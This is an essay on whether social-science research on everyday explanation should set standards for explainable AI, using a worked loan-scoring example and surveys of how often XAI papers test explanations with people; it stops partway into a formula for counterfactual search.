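# Can research on everyday explanation set the standard for explaining machine decisions?

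## The charge that explainable AI relies on its designers' intuition

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, often by producing an explicit explanation of a single decision. In the 1980s and early 1990s, engineers built explanation facilities into expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules. Michael van Lent and two colleagues coined the term "explainable AI" in 2004, in a paper on a system for small-unit military tactics. After a quiet period, interest returned in the 2010s, and in 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, asked for proposals on explainable AI. By then the most capable systems learned from data, and a neural network with millions of learned numbers contains no rule that its engineers could read out to a user.

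In the seminar talk *Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?*, Stumpf recalls three aims from that time. An explanation should cover a decision and the reasoning behind it, and it should increase people's understanding of the system. It should also be useful to people who know little about AI, so that they trust the system to an appropriate degree.

A "decision" here is any output of an AI system, whether the system sorts an image into a category or picks a robot's next action. The computer scientist Tim Miller (2018) uses the word this way in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, where he calls whoever gives an explanation the explainer and the person who receives it the explainee.

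The people who receive explanations vary a good deal. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. 62% had aimed their explanations at machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50% at experts in some other domain and 29% at non-experts (they could name more than one audience). The most common goals were understanding patterns in data and increasing trust, at 59% each, then debugging at 53%. Only 9% mentioned compliance with regulations. A designer's sense of a good explanation might serve the largest audience well enough, since those people are rather like the designers, so the dispute is about the other audiences.

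### A loan model and two ways to explain it

Two common products of the field are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. In the same survey, 71% of respondents had used the former and 26% the latter. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, likewise found that feature importance was the most common type of explanation in 312 papers that introduced a method between 2014 and 2020.

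A loan model small enough to work by hand shows what each looks like. It computes

score = 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in job − 2.0

and the bank approves every application that scores 0 or above. One applicant has an income of 40,000, 2 missed payments and 3 years in the job. The score is 2.0 − 1.6 + 0.3 − 2.0 = −1.3, so the bank refuses the loan.

A feature attribution lists input features with a number for how much each contributed to the output. The simplest version multiplies each weight by the applicant's value for that feature, which gives +2.0 for income, −1.6 for missed payments and +0.3 for years in the job. But many methods measure contributions against a reference case. Suppose the reference is a customer with an income of 60,000, no missed payments and 5 years in the job, who scores 1.5. The applicant scores 2.8 less, which divides into −1.0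 for income, −1.6 for missed payments and −0.2 for years in the job. Income now counts against the applicant, although it counted in their favour in the first list. Both lists describe the model correctly, and the model does not determine which one the bank should send.

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the system to decide otherwise. The applicant needs 1.3 more points, which an income of 66,000 or 16 years in the job would supply. With no missed payments the score would be 0.3, but with one it would still be −0.5. Mixed changes also work, since one missed payment and an income of 50,000 give exactly 0. Moshkovitz and colleagues present counterfactual explanations as a type with a clear objective, which is to find the smallest change in the input that alters the prediction. In the loan case, though, "smallest" is undefined until someone decides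 how much income equals one missed payment. Moshkovitz and colleagues also point out that a counterfactual can match the model perfectly and still be useless, for instance when it concerns the person's age.

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it describes what the system computed, and plausible to the degree that it seems right to the reader. Every statement about the loan in the last two paragraphs is faithful, but the designer still has to choose among them, and Miller objects to how designers make that choice.

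### Miller's argument

Miller makes the complaint in his long review and in a workshop paper with the psychologist Piers Howe and the computer scientist Liz Sonenberg. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, take their comparison from Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*. Cooper blames much badly designed software on the fact that programmers make the design decisions where interaction designers should. The programmers end up designing for themselves. Most AI researchers, the three authors write, are in the same way "building explanatory agents for ourselves". Between them, the two works contain an argument of roughly this form:

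1. An explanation of a machine decision is for a person, often one without technical knowledge, and it has to be useful to that person.
2. Most researchers in explainable AI judge whether an explanation is good by their own intuition.
3. The experts who understand a decision-making model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation of it is useful to a lay person.
4. Philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists already know a great deal about how people generate, select, evaluate and present explanations, and people will bring the same expectations to explanations from machines.

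Therefore explainable AI should build its methods on that research, and should evaluate them with data on human behaviour.

These claims need different kinds of support. Anyone can look into whether researchers rely on intuition by reading the papers. The claim that experts misjudge what helps lay people rests mainly on the analogy with Cooper's programmers. The workshop paper offers no experiment in which lay users tried the explanations that AI researchers thought best. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) provides some related evidence, citing earlier work in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about their understanding of explanation methods they had helped to craft. Miller relies on Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle for the claim that people carry their expectations over to machines. They argue that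 people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. Even if people do have these expectations, it takes a further argument to show that machines ought to meet them.

Miller and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than their talk of inmates suggests. They accept proxy studies, which stand in for experiments with human participants, as a valid way to evaluate a method, especially in early development. They do not want a human experiment in every paper.

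Miller also limits the argument to everyday explanation, in which an explainer, human or machine, tells a person why a particular event or decision occurred. An everyday explanation would answer "Why did the bank refuse me?" rather than "Why do people with missed payments default more often?", which asks about a general relationship and is closer to scientific explanation. He defends the limit by citing an observation in the AI literature that users lose trust when they cannot understand the particular behaviour or decisions they have seen. However, more than half of the practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed wanted to understand patterns in a dataset, and research on everyday explanation may have less to offer for that purpose.

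His review draws on over 250 publications, and he picks out four findings that he thinks most AI researchers do not know. People want contrastive explanations of why the fact (what happened, such as the refusal) occurred rather than the foil (the alternative the explainee had in mind, such as approval). They select one or two causes from a possibly infinite number and treat those as the explanation, and certain cognitive biases influence their choice. Probabilities and statistical generalisations satisfy them less than causes do, and the most likely explanation is not always the best one for them. Explanation is also social, as part of a conversation or interaction in which the explainer fits it to what he or she believes the explainee already believes.

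Some borrowing from other disciplines would not be an improvement by this standard. Miller and colleagues say that AI papers still cite two well-known theories that researchers on human explanation no longer accept as valid models. One is Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 account, which treats explanation as logical deduction. The other is Harold Kelley's 1967 covariation model, in which people attribute an effect to whatever varies along with it.

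### The 2017 scan of a reading list

Miller and colleagues used a reading list to check how much the field drew on research about human explanation. The organisers of a workshop on explainable AI at the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence had asked people to send in related papers, and on 16 May 2017 the workshop's website listed 23. At least part of the community considered these papers relevant, and because Miller and colleagues had no part in compiling the list, their thesis could not have biased the selection. They excluded a survey by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo because it summarises the research that they wanted AI researchers to read. Of the other 22 papers, they judged 17 to be about explainable AI and 5 to be off topic.

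Each paper got two scores. For its use of social science, a paper scored 1 if it cited at least one article that was mainly about how humans explain or attribute causes, supported its claims with data from experiments on human behaviour, and either came from outside computer science or contributed to the understanding of explanation in general. It scored 2 if it also described an algorithm for generating explanations that its authors had derived from such data. For validation, a paper scored 1 if its own evaluation used data from human behavioural studies and 0 if not.

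| The 17 on-topic papers | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | No score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of social-science research on explanation | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Validation with human behavioural data | 10 | 4 | n/a | 3 |

One paper is missing a score because the authors could not find a reference it cited, and three are missing scores because they were review or position papers with no method to evaluate. So 11 of the 17 papers drew on no social-science research on explanation, and 10 of the 14 that could have tested something on people did not. The authors write that four papers cited relevant social science and that one of those four built a model on it, but their table and paper-by-paper appendix both give five: four that cited it and a fifth that built on it.

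The appendix also shows that none of the 17 on-topic papers both used social science and reported human data, though Miller and colleagues do not make this comparison. The four with human data had no qualifying social science reference, and the five that used social science either ran no test or had nothing to test. Only an off-topic paper, in which Brenden Lake and two colleagues presented a program that learns new concepts, had the combination that Miller and colleagues recommend.

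Miller and colleagues concede most of the likely objections to this exercise. They call it a light scan, far from comprehensive and meant only as an illustration, and admit that some of the listed researchers may not consider their work explainable AI. Their only support for the wider claim about the field is their impression of other papers they had read. A critic could add that they scored the papers themselves, with a thesis to support, and that a missing citation is rather indirect evidence of reliance on intuition.

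Miller and colleagues make an exception for LIME, a feature-attribution method that explains one output of a classifier from how the classifier behaves on similar inputs. The paper that introduced it, by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, scored 0 for social science. Miller and colleagues still call the work remarkable, because the three developed their own understanding of how people evaluate explanations through a series of experiments with human participants. A research team can therefore get beyond its intuitions without reading any psychology if it studies its own users. Miller and colleagues recommend the existing research because many teams have no need or no means to run such experiments.

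### Whether the charge still holds

The largest later count looked at how many papers tested explanations with people. Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, including a professional librarian, spent three months refining searches of Scopus, a database of research publications. They found 18,254 papers, including preprints, with terms for explainable AI in the title or abstract. A narrower search for phrases such as "user interview" and "human feedback" left 253. Three people scored each of these, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation method with people. Those 128 are 0.7% of the original 18,254, the figure on which the paper's title is based. A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives 126 instead of 128, apparently by mistake. In the same article, Suh says the team had expected 30 or 40%.

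The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The narrower search covered only titles and abstracts, and its phrases do not include "user study", a very common name for this kind of test. The team did not read the 18,001 papers that fell outside the search, so the division treats all of them as untested. Suh and colleagues themselves consider an error by a factor of ten, which would put the share at about 7%. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had no trouble finding more: they analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times the 128. The more solid result is the 109 out of 237. Even among papers with an abstract that mentions something like human evaluation or feedback, 46% contain no test of the explanations on people, though some of those had used human data to train a model or as a baseline. (Suh and colleagues also report that none of the papers in the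 2017 scan included empirical testing. The scan's own table credits five, four on topic and one off.)

Counts that start from a narrower set of papers and examine each one give higher shares of papers that evaluate with users. Of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed from twelve major computer science conferences, one in five evaluated with users. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. Nauta and colleagues directly link this reliance on anecdotal evidence to Miller's phrase about researchers' intuition.

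The newest count, by Moshkovitz and colleagues, covers 617 papers since 2023 from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. By its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% included a user study. They checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but only about one of the 25 would have been about user studies, so the 11% is approximate. The same procedure found user studies in 19% of papers at a 2025 computer-vision conference and 20% at a 2025 language-processing conference. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Testing with people may also be more common in medicine. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap*, a trade-press article about a review of 371 publications, reports that 104 of them (28%)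 included expert or user-based validation and 178 had no validation of any kind.

By these figures, roughly a tenth to a fifth of explainability papers at the main AI conferences involve a test with people. That is far more than the title of the 2025 count suggests, but Miller's charge still applies to the large majority. It is hard to say whether things have improved since 2017, because 4 out of 14 papers on a workshop reading list are a poor baseline.

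However, a paper without a user study does not necessarily rest on intuition. Of the 617 papers, 56% claimed to have tested faithfulness, which is a question about the system and does not depend on what readers find convincing. Much of the research is also not meant to explain anything to lay people. Nearly a fifth of the papers were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the internal computations of neural networks, and Moshkovitz and colleagues do not aim their criticism at work that mainly seeks a scientific understanding of models. The charge does apply to papers that promise something to users, and those are common. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review in which 97% of the works claimed that their explanations served users, though most had run no user study. It also agrees that current methods give too much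 weight to the perspective of developers.

Designers can still rely on their own intuition when they run a user study. In many of the evaluations that Suh and colleagues read, researchers only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation that contained grammatical errors or logical flaws. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report the number of participants. Pičulin and colleagues judge that most of the studies in the 607 papers they reviewed lacked features such as a baseline or a placebo explanation for comparison, and poorly reflected real users and settings.

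The other half of the charge, that the field ignores social science, has had less attention. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) examined the references of 97 papers with user studies from five years of leading conferences. Only a few of the cited works were about cognition, though researchers who run user studies would be expected to know the psychology best. Rong and colleagues conclude that user evaluations use hardly any insights from the cognitive or social sciences. Suh and colleagues offer weaker evidence. Only 11 of their 253 papers cited the 2017 workshop paper, and 5 of those 11 had no human evaluation, about the same proportion as in the rest. But they did not count citations of Miller's longer review, so the figure probably understates his influence. In 2026 Moshkovitz and colleagues found that about 11% of the papers they counted claimed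 to have a formal definition of any kind, and they still recommended looking to philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for a definition of explanation.

Direct evidence about intuition is scarce, because published papers seldom record why their authors thought an explanation was good. The survey of 34 practitioners comes closest. It asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct. Five had not checked but expected the explanations to be correct because they matched their own expectations, and another 3 had not checked and were unsure. The most common check, reported by 15 respondents, was to compare explanations with expert knowledge, while 4 respondents had run a user study. When choosing a method, 18 respondents were guided by ease of implementation or good documentation, and only 10 by rigorous research backing. The sample is small and largely academic, and it may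 overrepresent people who like these methods. Still, 15 of the 34 said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Miller proposes to fill this gap with findings about people.

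## How findings about people could set a standard for machines

The findings that Miller collects describe people. Suppose psychologists find that rejected loan applicants prefer an explanation that names one cause to one that lists every input. That alone does not oblige the bank to name one cause. Written out, the step from finding to standard has a gap:

1. People prefer explanations with property X.
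2. (missing premise)
3. Therefore machine explanations ought to have X.

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that facts alone cannot entail a conclusion about what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on AI systems that learn human values from data, applies his point to records of human choices. The records show what people chose, and collecting more of them does not show what people ought to have chosen. An applicant might pick the shorter of two explanations because it taught them more or because they were in a hurry, and the researcher would record the same choice either way.

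Recent papers often go straight from line 1 to line 3. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) continues Miller's programme by turning social science observations about narrative into metrics for scoring explanations. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), which also builds on Miller, holds that because explanation is a social process, the explainee ultimately decides whether an explanation is sound. This is one substantive position among others. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) sorts explanation methods by their underlying assumptions about what makes an explanation good, and conformity with human understanding is only one of these.

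Miller says fairly little about line 2. He argues that people's biases and expectations "can improve human interactions with explanatory AI". His implied premise is that designers should do whatever improves the interaction. He also makes a weaker claim, that models of human explanation are a good place to start, which doesn't need this premise. A starting point differs from a standard because researchers can drop it when it fails, whereas they would use a standard to decide whether something has failed.

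*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) offers the neatest candidate for the missing premise, a principle of instrumental rationality. Given an epistemic end, meaning an end that concerns what someone believes or understands, a person ought to adopt certain means if and only if they further that end. If naming one cause helps the applicant understand the refusal, and understanding is the end, then the bank ought to name one cause. By the same principle, the bank has no reason to follow a preference that doesn't further the end. *The Specification Trap* argues that assuming a normative framework and then filling it in with data, as this approach does, only relocates Hume's gap. That seems right, but the remaining assumption is easier to accept, because few people would dispute that a rejected applicant should be able to understand the refusal.

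The remaining question is whether the properties people prefer or expect in an explanation help achieve such an end. There are three main arguments that they do, which start from the audience, the meaning of "explain" and what people use explanations for.

### The audience argument

Explanations are "always for someone, about something", according to *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), and an explanation fails if its recipient cannot understand it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that sends a rejected lay applicant the output of SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method.

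The simplest attribution for the loan model has the same problem. Its three numbers are correct, but they add up to +0.7, which looks like a reason to approve. Only someone who knows that the formula also subtracts 2.0 from every applicant's score could see why the bank refused.

By this argument, a machine explanation has to fit what is known about people's vocabulary, memory and attention, whether or not its designers find the result elegant. But the argument mostly just rules out explanations that people can't follow. It gives no reason to prefer telling the applicant that an income of 66,000 would have been enough over telling them that a clean payment record would have been, since anyone can follow either sentence. It is also about what people can understand, which data on their preferences measure only indirectly.

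An applicant knows whether an explanation makes sense to them, but not whether it is true of the bank's model. Martens and colleagues describe an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it, and nothing in the explanation would alert the reader. The claim in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* is therefore too strong, because explainees can decide whether an explanation is sufficient for them, but its soundness depends on the system.

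Martens and colleagues face a version of this problem. They define a good AI explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, the picture of a thing that a person uses to understand and predict it. Later they warn of a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation matches the doctor's mental model, even though the AI model does not match it. An explanation that fits the recipient's beliefs must therefore also fit the system.

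### The conceptual argument

A bolder view is that explaining simply means answering someone's contrastive why-question, which asks why one thing happened rather than another, so there is no gap to close. On this view, a text that answers no such question is not an explanation, however useful it might be otherwise. Miller and colleagues report that most philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists in the area hold that all why-questions are contrastive. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) defines the idea formally, starting from structural causal models, which are sets of equations stating how some variables determine others. An existing definition based on these models counts a fact as an explanation if, were it true, it would be an actual cause of the event. Miller extends this definition to make explanations relative to a contrast case, and demonstrates the result on classification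 and planning problems.

Pragmatists in the philosophy of science go further and hold that no explanation is ideal in every context. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) quotes a passage that describes explanation as "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context".

If the argument works, it gives designers a requirement on form, because a method with no place for the explainee's question cannot produce an explanation. But the premise is disputed. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations must be contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could handle the contrast anyway. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) reports John Worrall's objection that the contrastive approach does not apply to scientific explanation. A definition also does little to rank the explanations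 that satisfy it. "Your income was below 66,000" and "you had missed payments" both answer the question of why the bank refused rather than approved. And a developer who needs the list of weights to find a bug can still use it without calling it an explanation. Buchholz avoids the dispute by using "explanation" for whatever explanation methods produce.

The ordinary meaning of "explain" may also require something machines do not have. People often explain a person's decision by citing that person's reasons, such as a loan officer's worry that the applicant would not repay. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against philosophers who think that explanation methods reveal a model's reasons for its classifications. The bank may have had a reason for giving missed payments a weight of −0.8 in the loan model, but the formula does not contain one. Taylor (2023),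 in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, suggests working out what an explanation must be from people's reasons for wanting one. She finds that in many cases those reasons call for explanations that are difficult or impossible to get from automated systems. The conceptual argument could therefore yield a standard that no truthful explanation of a machine's decision meets.

### The functional argument

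The third argument treats people's preferences as evidence of which explanations are useful. *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective* (Lombrozo and Liquin, 2023) reviews research on when people ask "why?" and which answers satisfy them. People are more curious about an answer when they expect to learn something useful from it, and they find an explanation more satisfying when they think it helps them learn something useful. If those perceptions are mostly right, satisfying explanations will tend to teach people something, and perhaps help them predict events or intervene in them. The standard is then useful learning, an aim hardly anyone would reject, and people's preferences are a convenient sign that an explanation meets it.

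The weak point is the word "perceive". Lombrozo and Liquin themselves call these perceptions imperfect, though they still see evidence that people's selective way of seeking and judging explanations can play an important role in learning. "The bank refused you because you missed two payments" is short and satisfying, and it seems informative, but a loan applicant could easily conclude, wrongly, that the bank would have accepted one missed payment. People's sense of what makes a useful explanation also presumably developed with other people and physical objects, and it may not carry over to a trained model, which may not behave like either.

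One way to avoid relying on perceptions is to measure the usefulness directly. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the value of an explanation as the improvement it brings on a stated decision task. The task has a set of possible actions, an unknown state of the world and a payoff for each combination. Let R be the best average payoff that an ideal reasoner could reach with given information. They prove that

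R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

so an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation. The explanation in their setting is computed from the features and the prediction, and an ideal reasoner who has both could already use everything in it. (Their ideal reasoner also knows how the features, predictions and states of the world go together statistically. A loan applicant who has never seen the bank's formula is far from that position.)

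It follows that explanations are valuable only because people fall short of the ideal. To know whether an explanation will help, a designer therefore has to know how people fall short, which is a question for psychology. This is about the best support decision theory could give Miller's programme, but it means researchers should look at how people perform with an explanation, and count satisfaction only so far as it predicts performance.

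Guo and colleagues also calculate how much room for improvement a task leaves. In an example based on hospital records and chest X-rays, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not ordering one always scores 0.5. An ideal reasoner who used all the patient data would score about 0.12 more than one who ignored the data and treated everyone alike, an improvement of roughly 25%. No explanation method can raise a doctor's score above the ideal reasoner's, and a real doctor already achieves some of that improvement unaided. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

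### Preferences that are biases

Some psychological findings are hard to accept as a standard for anyone. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) mentions Joshua Knobe's finding that people see a harmful side effect as more intentional than an otherwise identical helpful one. If people judge machines the same way, rejected loan applicants will be more likely than successful ones to think the system meant to do what it did. The loan formula has no intentions, so an explanation that attributed intentions to it would be false, however natural it seemed.

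A defender of Miller can reply that biases still matter to a designer, who has to predict what readers will conclude. For example, a bank that knows applicants read too much into a single cause can add that one missed payment would also have led to a refusal. The finding improves the explanation here because the designer uses it to counteract the bias. Miller's phrase about biases improving the interaction does not distinguish this case from one in which the designer gives people what they like.

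To tell biases from useful preferences, researchers need another measure, such as whether people predict the system better or make better choices when given the explanations they prefer. The preference for simple explanations, for example, could be a bias or could be useful. The functional argument can therefore answer the objection only with separate evidence for each preference.

### Everyday or scientific explanation

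Another objection is that Miller chose the wrong model when he limited his argument to everyday explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that much explainable AI replaces a complicated system with a simpler one that behaves similarly, often only near a particular case. This resembles scientific models such as Newton's physics, which is good enough for much day-to-day engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Newton's physics is useful to people who know where it fails, but a lay person who is given a simplified model of an AI system as "the explanation" usually does not know where that model fails.

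The loan formula is too simple to need approximating, but suppose the bank adds a rule to refuse everyone with three or more missed payments. A linear approximation fitted around the applicant with two missed payments would not capture the rule. It would imply that an income of 82,000 is enough for someone with three missed payments and three years in the job, when the bank would refuse that person at any income. The choice of nearby cases also affects the result. LIME and SHAP give different weights to the surrounding cases, and Mittelstadt and colleagues see no way to say in advance that one weighting is better.

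The conclusion of Mittelstadt and colleagues, however, supports Miller. People who call for explanations in AI usually ask about a particular decision or model, so they are asking for everyday explanations. The researchers therefore want methods that are contrastive, selective and interactive. They see the existing methods' resemblance to scientific models as a problem and a reason to move closer to everyday explanation.

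Some newer work looks to science for the standard. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) separates the practical need to verify AI recommendations from the scientific goal of understanding how a model produces valid knowledge. It reserves rigorous explanation for the latter, and argues that users are often better served by certified outputs and professional trust than by an account of how the system works internally. If so, much of Miller's audience would need no explanation of the model. But certification does not help in every case. Buchholz imagines Anne, who believes a bank turned her down because her salary was too low, when in fact her application contained transposed digits. Certifying the model would not tell her about the mistake.

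*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) takes its standard from constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's philosophy of science. On this view, a theory has to be useful in practice and empirically adequate, which roughly means that it agrees with everything observable, but it does not have to be literally true. Although this standard comes from science, it also takes users into account, because usefulness depends on them. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) similarly recommends combining causal reasoning with attention to the needs of different stakeholders in medical AI.

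### A standard that does not start from preference

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman offers the most developed alternative. He adapts James Woodward's manipulationist account, on which an explanation tells people what would have happened if things had been different. Such an explanation consists of a generalisation and a statement of the actual case. The generalisation has to give approximately the right output for the actual input and be right about at least one other input that leads to a different output.

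By this test, "with an income of 66,000 the bank would have approved" is not yet an explanation, because it gives one alternative case and no rule. The applicant cannot tell whether 64,000 would have been enough. "With your record, the bank approves anyone who earns 66,000 or more" is an explanation. A deeper one would be "after three years in the job, an applicant needs an income of 34,000, plus 16,000 for each missed payment", which covers many more cases because it gives the correct answer for every payment record.

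Buijsman counts an explanation as deeper when it is more abstract, broader or more accurate. A standard illustration of abstractness is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet card, "because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at other reds too. Abstraction can go too far, though. If red things, food and tickling all count as stimulating, "because the card was stimulating" covers even more cases but explains less. Buijsman therefore also wants the explanation to leave out whatever is irrelevant to the case.

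The account is attractive because anyone with access to the model can check many of these properties without running a survey. It still relies partly on human judgement, because its examples depend on readers finding "red" better than "scarlet" and "stimulating" worse than both. This is again intuition, though that of philosophers instead of engineers. The account also needs a way to stop short of the most accurate generalisation, which is the model itself. Presenting the whole model would be harmless for the loan formula, but no reader could use a neural network's millions of numbers as an explanation. Setting the limit by what readers can follow would bring back the audience argument.

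Buijsman (2026) has since revised the account in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, and now argues that machine-learning systems are abstract mathematical objects. Running one on a computer involves causes, such as electrical charges in a chip, but the function that people want explained contains no causes. It has only counterfactual dependence, which means that with a different input, the output would have been different. The tests in the loan example stay the same, but Miller's finding that people want causes becomes awkward to apply. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit?" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy?", and that recipients may expect an answer about real causes when the explanation covers only the model.

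### Standards that vary with the goal

Perhaps there is no single standard to find. Martens and colleagues call the problem of defining a good explanation ill-defined, because the answer varies with the recipient, the recipient's goal and the circumstances. They list five purposes, which range from getting people to adopt a system to exposing its errors. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) also draws on Woodward but proposes judging each kind of explanation by the interventions it is meant to support. Even the simple loan model calls for different explanations:

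| Who asks, and why | What would serve the purpose |
| --- | --- |
| The applicant, to get a loan next year | The income needed with the same payment record |
| The applicant, to check for a mistake | The inputs the bank used: 40,000, 2 missed payments, 3 years |
| A regulator, to check the bank's policy | The whole formula |
| The bank, to keep the applicant's goodwill | Whichever true statement applicants resent least |

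A standard that varies in this way can still be strict. Buchholz holds that the topic, the recipient and the goal together constrain which methods are suitable, and that ignoring them is a mistake. Once these three are fixed, findings about people count as facts about what works. A finding about applicants who want to reapply would then be weak evidence about regulators, so researchers would have to test a result again before applying it to another row of the table.

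Means-end reasoning does not determine whose goal should count, and the goals conflict. The explanation that helps the applicant reapply also reveals the bank's income threshold, which Martens and colleagues list as a possible harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues worry about explainers who choose an explanation to discourage people from contesting a decision. Such explainers could use psychological research very effectively, and they would satisfy Buchholz's principle as applied to their own goal.

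Recent philosophy has not settled this. Cheon (2025) finds three questions unresolved about the principle that AI should be explicable: what it is for, to whom it applies and which kinds of explanation would meet it. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, separates the proximate aim of explaining some aspect of a model from people's ultimate aims in doing so. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that existing methods are designed for accurate representation, whereas decision-makers need guidance for action, and it proposes plausibility and usefulness as criteria. But an explanation can be plausible without being useful. The applicant who expects one missed payment to be acceptable has a plausible explanation, but acting on it would have no effect.

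### Experts' explanations as the target

Another option is to skip general properties and copy good examples. In a 2020 case study, *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, Tesic and Hahn asked experts to explain inferences in these networks, which are diagrams of variables with probabilities attached. A program can use such a network to calculate, for instance, how likely a disease is given some test results. They report that concrete cases quickly moved the discussion past abstract "virtues" to specific targets that a machine could emulate. The cases also exposed limitations in the existing algorithms for explaining these networks.

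How experts explain is another fact about people, so this approach also needs a bridging premise, presumably that experts explain well. This premise is easier to check for Bayesian networks, because the correct inference can be calculated and compared with what the expert says. It is less certain elsewhere. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that doctors can explain why they chose a treatment, for example because it had worked for patients with similar symptoms. That kind of explanation is more relevant to a decision-support system. Buijsman also notes that people can often tell whether someone drives well without being able to say how they drive themselves. Experts may likewise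 be better at judging explanations than at producing them, in which case researchers should ask them to do both.

Miller's complaint about experts also applies here, since an explanation that satisfies a specialist may not help a patient or a loan applicant. An experienced loan officer who explains a refusal is describing how loan officers think. The bank's model may have reached the same decision differently, so an explanation copied from the officer could be a good account of the officer's decision without describing the model's.

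## Contrastive explanations that answer "why this rather than that"

Miller's review helped make counterfactual explanations popular, because they appear to offer the contrast people look for when they ask why. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, count more than 100 methods for generating them. Philosophers developed the idea that people want contrasts before these methods existed, and they also worked out which facts can answer a contrastive question.

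Whether an answer is good can depend on the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. Miller points out that "because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed, but a bad one if the questioner expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would have explained that too.

In 1988 Germund Hesslow proposed that people explain differences between things. On his account, someone who asks why a house burned down wants to know why this house burned when other houses did not. Oxygen was necessary for the fire but cannot explain the difference, because the other houses also had oxygen. A short circuit can explain it if the other houses had none.

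Peter Lipton proposed a similar rule for facts and foils in 1990, the Difference Condition. An answer to "why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. The cause does not need to make P likely. In a standard example, Jones has paresis, a complication that only a few people with syphilis develop. His syphilis still explains why he rather than Smith has paresis, provided Smith never had syphilis.

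Miller illustrates contrastive questions with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods by these features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

A user asks why the program labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle. The program's answer is that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. Mentioning the missing stinger would be pointless, since beetles have none either. If the picture is labelled a beetle and the user asks "why not a fly?", mentioning the legs would also be pointless, since both insects have six. The only difference between them in the table is the number of eyes.

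The Difference Condition rules out some answers but often allows several. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, and the condition gives no reason to cite the legs instead. It does make explaining easier. Lipton argued that one can answer a contrastive question without knowing all the causes of the fact, because only the differences matter. Miller complains that most AI work on such questions misses this advantage, since it gives two complete explanations, one for the fact and one for the foil, and leaves the user to find the difference.

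### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation supplies the difference by changing the input until the system outputs the foil. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, set out the usual way to find such a change, which comes from Sandra Wachter and colleagues. A program looks for the input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

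ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C · θ(x′, x)

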